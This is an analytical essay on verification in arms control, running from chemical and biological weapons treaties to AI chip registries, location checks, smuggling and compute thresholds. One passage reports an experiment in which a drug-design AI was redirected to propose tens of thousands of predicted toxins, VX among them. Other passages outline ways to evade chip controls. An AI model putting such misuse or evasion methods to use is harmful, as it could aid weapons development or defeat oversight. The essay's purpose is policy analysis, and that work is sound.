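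Britain gave its authority an advisory committee from industry, universities and scientific societies to make it better informed. That seems wise, because officials are unlikely to hear of a strange order for an unlisted chemical unless a chemist or a salesman tells them. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well other governments do the job. Perry Robinson found little on the public record, apart from the export controls that members of the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, apply to a limited number of unlisted chemicals. Governments can also mark their declarations confidential, and the OPCW's head complained at the time that some did so too freely.

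### How a list goes out of date

The Novichok nerve agents were public knowledge long before they were on the schedules. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed the programme's existence in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still said they had too little information to comment. Governments acted only after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands put forward one proposal and Russia another, and the members adopted both in November 2019. These were the first additions to the schedules since the convention took effect, and they came into force in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

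The drafters made the four new entries broad. According to the Handbook on Chemicals, its 2024 edition includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals. Even so, the entries did not cover the related agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny less than three months after they took effect.

Some of the delay was probably deliberate. A government that asks for a secret agent to be added to a public list has to disclose the agent's structure, which may help others make it. But governments and companies do not have to report chemicals that are left off the list. The purpose test covers unlisted agents, so the legal ban does not depend on disclosure. Undisclosed agents are still harder for inspectors to recognise, because OPCW teams identify a sample by comparing it with a database of known chemicals.

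An experiment published in 2022 suggested that the list might fall much further behind. Spiez, a Swiss government laboratory, had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. The company's scientists normally used their AI model to propose new drug molecules while avoiding toxic ones, but for this experiment they had it look for toxic molecules. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that in under six hours the model proposed some 40,000 molecules it predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, along with many molecules the team had never seen.

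The 40,000 molecules are only predictions, and the researchers made none of them. Some would be less poisonous than predicted, and others would be unstable or very hard to make. A poisoner would still need a laboratory, ingredients and a way to deliver the poison. The experiment is better evidence of the limits of lists than of the danger of an attack. Members of the CWC had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals in 26 years, and agreeing on four new entries after Salisbury took them twenty months. They could not assess tens of thousands of candidates that way, and publishing the candidates would be reckless. They do not need to list them, because the general-purpose criterion already covers them all.

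In October 2024 the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the convention, and in 2025 its scientific advisers began a temporary working group on AI. Their work covers both AI's dangers, such as help with designing or making new agents, and its possible uses for inspectors, such as faster analysis of samples.

### Agent lists and fermenter volumes in the biological talks

Supporters of the BWC wanted a system like the CWC's, and revelations about secret programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq added to the pressure for one. In 1991 the United States blocked formal negotiations because it thought no international body could verify compliance, but its position softened under President Clinton. In September 1994 the members assigned a body called the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began the following year.

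The draft soon filled with square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. In a paper by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), even the word "verification" in "verification protocol" was in brackets. By 1998 governments were discussing which sites a member should declare. The candidates included vaccine factories, possibly only those above a certain capacity, and other plants that grew microbes in bulk but did not work with any listed agent. For these other plants, the draft set a minimum total volume of either 100 or 1,000 litres for their fermenters, the tanks used to grow microbes.

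The two options differ tenfold, which suggests that the number had little to do with any natural boundary. By volume alone, a small brewery would exceed both figures. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because the same equipment can be used for both. He also warns that governments choose thresholds to suit themselves. In talks on conventional arms, he writes, China always took care to propose figures that covered American weapons and left out its own.

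The most bitter dispute was over the purpose of lists and quantities. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes it in *The BWC Protocol*. Russia had insisted in 1994 that the mandate include "definitions of terms and objective criteria". In 1995 it proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological agent" and "hostile purposes". It also wanted to treat the list of agents as a definitive statement of the threat and to set threshold quantities for pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that held less than the threshold would count as complying with the convention, while holding more would be evidence of a breach.

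There were reasonable arguments for this. Article I of the BWC sets no quantity limits, so inspectors who found a few litres of a dangerous culture would have had no common standard for judging it, and the verdict might have depended on the accused government's relations with the others. A company or a ministry could reasonably ask to know in advance what quantity would be too much. The CWC defines its main terms and has a one-tonne ceiling, and the BWC's members had agreed in 1994 to consider objective criteria.

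Western delegations replied that a protocol defining the terms of Article I would in effect amend the convention while bypassing its amendment procedure. Amendments to the BWC bind only the states that accept them, and definitions in a protocol would have had a similar effect, leaving some members under the old wording and others under a narrower one. Ward's main objection was that the thresholds would create legal "safe harbors". A government could keep a small amount of anthrax for war, and nobody could challenge it as long as it stayed under the limit. Perry Robinson, writing during the talks, thought it essential that any lists in the protocol not come to limit the scope of the treaty.

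Ward goes further and accuses Russia of trying to protect an illegal programme of its own. The accusation fits some of Russia's other positions. At first, Russia wanted to let only the Security Council, where it has a veto, authorise challenge investigations. It later proposed to bar evidence from defectors, and it opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union had hidden the cause of one such outbreak in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk. According to Ward, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it did not know what the words meant. This evidence is circumstantial, and Ward was hardly neutral. But the objection to safe harbours holds whatever Russia's motives were, because the same thresholds would have protected any government that wanted to cheat.

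Russia's thresholds would have settled, or at least strongly suggested, whether a holding was lawful. The CWC's thresholds do not do this. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical avoids a declaration, but making it for an army to use as a poison still breaks the treaty. A protocol could have set thresholds for declarations without setting any for compliance, and that would have been the better choice.

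### Why a small sample defeats a fixed quantity

Even with perfect good faith, nobody could have chosen a sound number. Plutonium in a vault does not increase, but bacteria double, and the time needed to grow a given amount is:

time = doubling time × log₂(amount wanted ÷ amount at the start)

Because bacteria multiply exponentially, a stricter limit would delay a cheat very little. If negotiators cut the permitted amount to a thousandth, a cheat would need only about ten more doublings, or five hours for a bacterium that divides every half hour under ideal conditions. Real production is slower, but Ward estimates that a legitimate factory could turn starter cultures into a substantial quantity within days, which is still much too quick for annual declarations or occasional visits to catch.

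He concludes that a government no longer needs to stockpile biological weapons. It could keep a few samples and take over a vaccine plant when it decided to attack. The equipment to make a devastating amount might fit in one room, and it is on sale almost everywhere. He somewhat understates the difficulty, since the government would also need to have worked out beforehand how to process, store and spread the agent. Those preparations can leave traces that a count of pathogens would not reveal, such as unusual tests or a military unit that trains with sprayers.

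The talks ended in 2001. In March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, introduced a compromise text that defined biological weapons by repeating Article I word for word and gave threshold quantities only a token mention. Russia was dissatisfied. In May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old bracketed draft, and on 25 July the United States withdrew its support for a protocol. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because some developing countries also wanted to dismantle export controls they regarded as discriminatory. His evidence of deadlock is convincing, although nobody can know whether other governments would have compromised if the United States had not withdrawn its support.

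### Iraq's missing growth media

United Nations inspectors tried to draw up something like a nuclear material balance for biology. They counted growth medium, the nutrient powder on which laboratories grow bacteria, rather than the germs themselves. Unlike germs, growth medium does not multiply, and a country often has to import it.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) that it had done only defensive biological research. Inspectors then obtained records from foreign suppliers showing that Iraq had bought almost 40 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, but hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. UNSCOM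 supervised the demolition of the main production site, Al Hakam, in 1996.

The same calculations then became misleading. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but it could not prove how much it had made, used, lost or thrown away. Inspectors estimated from the unaccounted-for growth medium and the capacity of Iraq's fermenters that it could have made at most about 25,000 litres. President George W. Bush cited that amount in his State of the Union address in January 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for it and had given no evidence of destroying it. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, was more careful. He told the Security Council in February that many banned items were unaccounted for, and that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month.

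The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stocks of biological weapons. In its 2004 report it concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its undeclared weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, and found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. Iraqi scientists later told investigators that they had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it.

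Inspectors at a nuclear plant can compare material unaccounted for with the error they expect from their instruments. UNSCOM could not do this, because the gap in Iraq's accounts came from burnt or missing papers, lies, spillage and honest ignorance, and none of those has a standard error. Growth medium also spoils, and the amount of anthrax a tonne yields depends on the recipe and the skill of the staff. The material balance was therefore weak evidence of what existed in 2003, though it was strong evidence that Iraq was lying in 1995, because 17 tonnes of growth medium was far beyond any peaceful need.

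### The American AI proposal and the talks in Geneva

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Experts on the convention disagreed about how useful AI would be, but he found none who thought it could fill the gap in verification by itself. Fluegel advised them to worry less about technical details and use the president's interest while it lasted.

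The passage gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that it took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no background paper followed. The administration explained itself at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped questions about how to make sure such a system worked.

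Most of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, but they would not amount to verification. The BWC has no compulsory declarations, so an AI system would mostly have published papers, trade data and whatever governments chose to send. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI could improve how members compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Governments would also need to trust the system. An accused government would want to know who had built it and what data it used, and a false alarm could do as much damage as Iraq's growth media did.

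The formal talks have continued separately in the BWC working group. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. The working group met again in February and August 2026.

Its draft report contains no verification system, but would set up another, open-ended working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. CBW Events reported in August 2025 that many governments liked the idea of the group meeting for 20 working days a year. They disagreed about its scope, reviving one of the disputes of 2001. Some wanted to verify only the ban on weapons, while others also wanted to include the promise in Article X to share biological technology for peaceful purposes.

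In August 2026 a small group under Dutch leadership found a compromise on what the new body might discuss, using language from Article I, and governments have now agreed on almost all of that passage. By the end of the session, they had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events. That figure overstates the progress, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the remaining text includes some of the hardest points. Governments still differed over when decisions should require consensus. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, adds that export controls also remained deeply contested.

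The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments in a video message to agree on the report that week and warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. If they agree, the report will go to the review conference in 2027, and the new group will then have to decide what governments should declare about their laboratories and factories.

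## AI chips as objects to be counted

Inspectors can keep useful accounts of plutonium but not of anthrax, mostly because the two substances behave differently. Many proposals for controlling AI assume that advanced chips are closer to plutonium. Chips resemble plutonium in that they come in separate pieces and a handful of factories make them. But chips do not get used up, give off no radiation, and have far more peaceful uses than plutonium does.

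### What makes an object fit for accounting

The nuclear, chemical and biological cases suggest six properties that an object needs before a count of it means much.

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the forbidden act | Yes, several kilograms | Yes, but a tiny sample is enough | Yes for the largest models, in thousands |
| Scarce | Few plants can make them | Any competent laboratory can grow them | Few factories make the most advanced ones |
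| Countable | By weight, with some error | Not usefully, because they multiply | One by one |
| Detectable | They emit radiation | Barely | One chip, barely; a large cluster needs a lot of power |
| Used up or held in one place | Mostly in known stores and plants; reactors consume some | No | Not used up; movable, and usable from abroad |
| Distinguishable from harmless goods | Yes | No | The hardware, yes; its use, no |

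Accounting for a material requires more than being able to count it. United Nations inspectors in Iraq could weigh growth medium, but a gap in their figures still misled people in 2003. Someone must also be able to check the explanation for every decrease. When plutonium leaves a store, it goes through a door, into a reactor or into waste, and inspectors can watch all three.

### The case for counting compute

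Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute (the chips and the work they do) is the easiest part of AI to govern. They give four reasons. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that needs a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can pass on a copy. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed is known. And its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

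There is strong evidence that a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that etch patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The American company Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

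Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and trained models low on detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the order seems right.

Their list leaves out whether chips get used up and whether an inspector can tell harmful chips from harmless ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address part of this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by asking how specialised each resource is. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised, so inspectors could check them without disturbing owners of phones and laptops. Electricity and water are less suitable because many other industries use them.

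### Why a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium. Miners and enrichment plants turn ore into enriched uranium, while factories turn silicon into chips that developers use to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both can be monitored. But they acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, while a chip does the processing. A chip is closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

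A centrifuge is a durable machine that does a certain amount of separative work each year, and a chip similarly performs a certain number of operations. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier training example would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a full year. An inspector who counts the chips can work out the most computation they could do, but not how much they did or for what purpose. Training doesn't use up the chips, so the count can match the records even if the owner has broken every rule about training.

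At an enrichment plant, inspectors can check for missing uranium by weighing it, because whatever uranium-235 goes in has to come out in the product or the tails. They can't do the same at a data centre, because people can copy both the data that goes in and the model weights that come out without using up the original.

Nuclear inspectors have also had less success counting equipment than counting material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the number of installed centrifuges and let inspectors monitor the manufacture of key parts, so equipment can be counted when a government agrees to it. The count lapsed once inspectors lost access to the workshops in 2021. This experience with centrifuges is probably a better guide to chip accounting than the experience with plutonium.

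Counting chips helps verify some rules more than others. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a cap on the computing power somebody may own requires only declarations of ownership and assurance that nobody has a large hidden cluster. Verifying a rule about what developers may train also requires evidence of what the chips are doing.

### How a chip account would run

Sastry and colleagues suggest that manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique identifier and that producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. Auditors could then trace a missing chip to its last registered holder. A factory might underreport its output, so inspectors would compare its reports with its purchases of materials or put instruments on the production line. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips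 at or near the leading edge as of 2023.

Owners would then declare their data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would draw up a balance much like a nuclear one:

missing chips = (opening stock + new chips − retired chips) − chips found

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 registered chips, receives 300,000 and scraps 50,000. It should end the year with 1,250,000. Chips are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so imprecise weighing can't explain a difference between that total and the actual count.

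Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a state has secretly removed 10,000 of the 1,000,000 chips on its list, then under the IAEA's sampling formula an inspector needs to check only 231 at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the state has removed only 100, the inspector has to check 22,763. Sampling therefore works well against the large diversions that would matter most for a leading model, but poorly against small ones.

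That calculation holds only if the inspector recognises a fake. A cheat could copy a serial number onto an older chip or leave an empty casing in the rack. One possible defence is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. Ansari considers this promising but says its security needs more research.

Between visits, a registry could check locations electronically. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area where the chip could be. A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing its secret key or relaying signals by an unusually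 fast route. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The method is cheap but imprecise. Delays in ordinary networks widen the area where a chip could be, which matters near a border. A chip that is switched off does not reply, so an inspector would have to find out whether an unresponsive chip was broken, in storage or in another country.

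Chip retirement needs the same care as production, because a data centre could hide missing chips by reporting them as scrap. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and perhaps exempt people who own only a few. An exemption would spare universities and small firms much paperwork, but it would also encourage a large buyer to split its purchases among many small companies, as a chemical firm can stay below the CWC's thresholds by spreading production over several sites.

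The opening stock might be the hardest entry to establish in an inventory of AI chips. Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and sales have grown quickly since. Nobody registered those chips for a treaty, and some have already changed hands. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the opening stock from sales records and visits, and any errors would carry into every later balance.

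### What exists and what is still research

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, and Baker and colleagues try to fill that gap. They want inspectors to be able to confirm that declared training happened as described, that the resulting models pass agreed tests, that known data centres are not secretly doing other work, and that no hidden data centres exist. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

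| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Commercial versions exist; versions that could withstand a hostile state need research |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power and other signals, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Simple meters exist; the methods of analysis are unfinished |
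| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties |

The chip's own security features would give the clearest view, but they have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and its rival AMD use to protect computations. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems because governments can add them to existing data centres, but such devices can only estimate what a chip is doing. The layers that rely on people are ready sooner, and how well they work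 depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

Ansari sorts 20 possible hardware controls by readiness and reaches a similar result. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. A chip registry and software location checks need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough. Meters inside the chip that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in off-switches still need research. No one has yet moved beyond the idea stage on a system that would prevent chips from starting a training run until several governments jointly approved it.

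The controls a treaty most needs are thus among the least developed. Even those in use have limits. Software can recognise AI training in a data centre with about 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

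Perfect security may not be necessary. Ansari thinks even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and would more likely plant a flaw during design or manufacture that affected a whole production run. He therefore recommends making tampering detectable, as the IAEA does with its seals, rather than impossible.

### Smuggling and hidden clusters

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a test of chip accounting, although a somewhat unfair one because there is no registry. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which people used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

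Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, refers to an allegation involving $2 billion, which would be at most about 67,000 chips at $30,000 each. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield as saying that the diversion is small according to most assessments.

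Smuggled chips may well be a small share of all the chips sold. But 10,000 are enough for a large training run, and the uncertainty in these estimates is many times that number. Inspectors at a big reprocessing plant have a similar problem, because their annual error is several significant quantities. A registry could greatly reduce the uncertainty about chips, though, because chips can be counted one by one, while inspectors have to estimate how much nuclear material is stuck in the plant's pipes.

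A radiation detector at a port may pick up plutonium, but a crate of AI servers gives off nothing unusual for customs officers to detect. The chips are easier to detect once they are running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is some 70 times the power of the small secret centrifuge plant that the physicist Marvin Miller described. Infrared images can reveal the heat, but not whether the computers are training AI or forecasting the weather. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training by its power use.

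A cheat could also spread the chips among several ordinary buildings. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected over the public internet. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep pace as the largest models grow. If it can, inspectors will lose much of the advantage they now get from the size of data centres.

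A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who controls it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Some such firms leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A chip in a Californian data centre would pass any location check, whoever owned or rented it. A registry would therefore need to record owners and large customers as well as addresses.

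### Chinese production and American location rules

No count of Taiwanese or American exports will include the chips that China makes for itself. Mills reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. Some experts say Chinese factories are several generations behind, while others see near parity with recent Western designs. Export controls may have encouraged China to catch up. A worldwide count would require an agreement with China to open its factories to inspectors.

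In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where their chips are. In November 2026, legislators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. His account fits the engineering literature, in which software location checks are among the easier controls.

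The text that a House committee approved in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and let it choose among electronic location checks, periodic audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This is a real weakness, because a smuggler could borrow servers for the day of an audit more easily than a state could borrow plutonium for an inspection. The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not produce a full national account.

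Controlling AI chips depends heavily on what sellers know about their customers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials had pointed to gaps in the company's checks. In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Their letter does not prove that it had. With a compulsory registry, the government would not have to reconstruct sales afterwards from a seller's files.

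### When better monitoring is better spying

Even a workable account of chips must be acceptable to rival governments. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry and other legitimate activities. Inspectors need closer access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

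Missiles in silos are easy to monitor, since satellites can count them and nobody uses a silo for anything else. Biotechnology is hard to monitor because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Uranium enrichment seems to fall in between. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but few industries depend on what they might see there.

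AI chips are easy to distinguish from other goods, but their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Those uses are also becoming highly integrated, and one cluster may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency in the same week. Counting chips is therefore similar to counting missile silos, but checking what they do is more like inspecting a fermenter, which can make either vaccines or biological weapons.

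Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. Each side might check compliance by asking for the other's chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. The data could also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks were and how often its laboratories ran experiments. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in the data, but it would also help spies draw other conclusions from it, including from data they had stored for years.

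He thinks this creates a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Such demands need not follow from technical evidence. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology.

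The argument is persuasive for monitoring what chips do. It applies less to counting them, because the number and location of chips reveal much less than records of what they compute. Locations can still be sensitive, because a large data centre would be an attractive target for bombing, as Iran's nuclear sites were.

Daley calls his main remedy filterability. Inspectors would receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run had exceeded the limit, and the inspected country could check exactly what they had collected and kept. He accepts that some information will always leak, and that nobody yet knows whether the method would work against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides' scientists to start joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban.

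### The critics' case and the replies

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need. The commentary adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful. It recommends relying on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

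Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They expect progress in hardware and software to erode controls on compute, which they regard as a temporary way to gain time. They also accept that anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model needs far fewer chips. The point about degrees partly supports their case. One missing significant quantity of plutonium may mean a bomb, but a country that hides 1 per cent of its chips gains only a little, so chip inspectors could tolerate larger errors. That would change if a small cluster became enough to build something catastrophic.

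In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to counting more fundamentally. They consider AI a general industrial capability to which arms control's method of counting and capping does not apply. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a fraud without any change in the inventory. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. According to their note, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper with most of the technical argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.

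They are right that an inventory cannot reveal how somebody uses a model. That is a decisive objection to counting alone, but not to combining a count with other checks, as Baker and colleagues propose. The prediction about cheating is harder to assess. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. He was writing before inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium in 2025. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards, if inspectors can examine chips without exposing secrets. The methods for doing so are still unfinished.

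*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. It concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we also learn from seeing which policies would not transfer. Centrifuges are a good example, since inspectors can count them but learn less from doing so than from counting nuclear material.

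Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States and its allies deny advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They acknowledge that current enforcement has gaps, citing a Reuters review in which at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. Stricter denial would require officials to know who has each large batch of chips, where it is and who is renting it. The United States would therefore need much of the same registry even if it never signed a treaty, though it could build one without asking China to open its data centres.

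## Training-compute thresholds compared with significant quantities

An inspector can count chips to work out the most computation a data centre could do. Several laws instead attach duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. Such a compute threshold resembles the IAEA's significant quantity, since both give officials a number to apply to a vague danger. The agency has used 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s, but a compute threshold goes out of date much faster because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

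### The thresholds in force

The two main thresholds are 10^25 operations, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

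| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
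| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large companies must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |

None of these laws forbids training a large model. Their thresholds work more like the tonnage figures in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which determine who has to declare a plant. The European threshold is also only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable.

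California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A company comes under the law once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, but it has to publish a report only on the models that exceed it. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small firm that rents many chips for one run avoids most of them.

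### A draft treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses compute thresholds much more aggressively. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks building AI far more capable than humans with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

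The prohibition would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban new training at a scale developers had already passed. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They expect negotiators to adjust the numbers.

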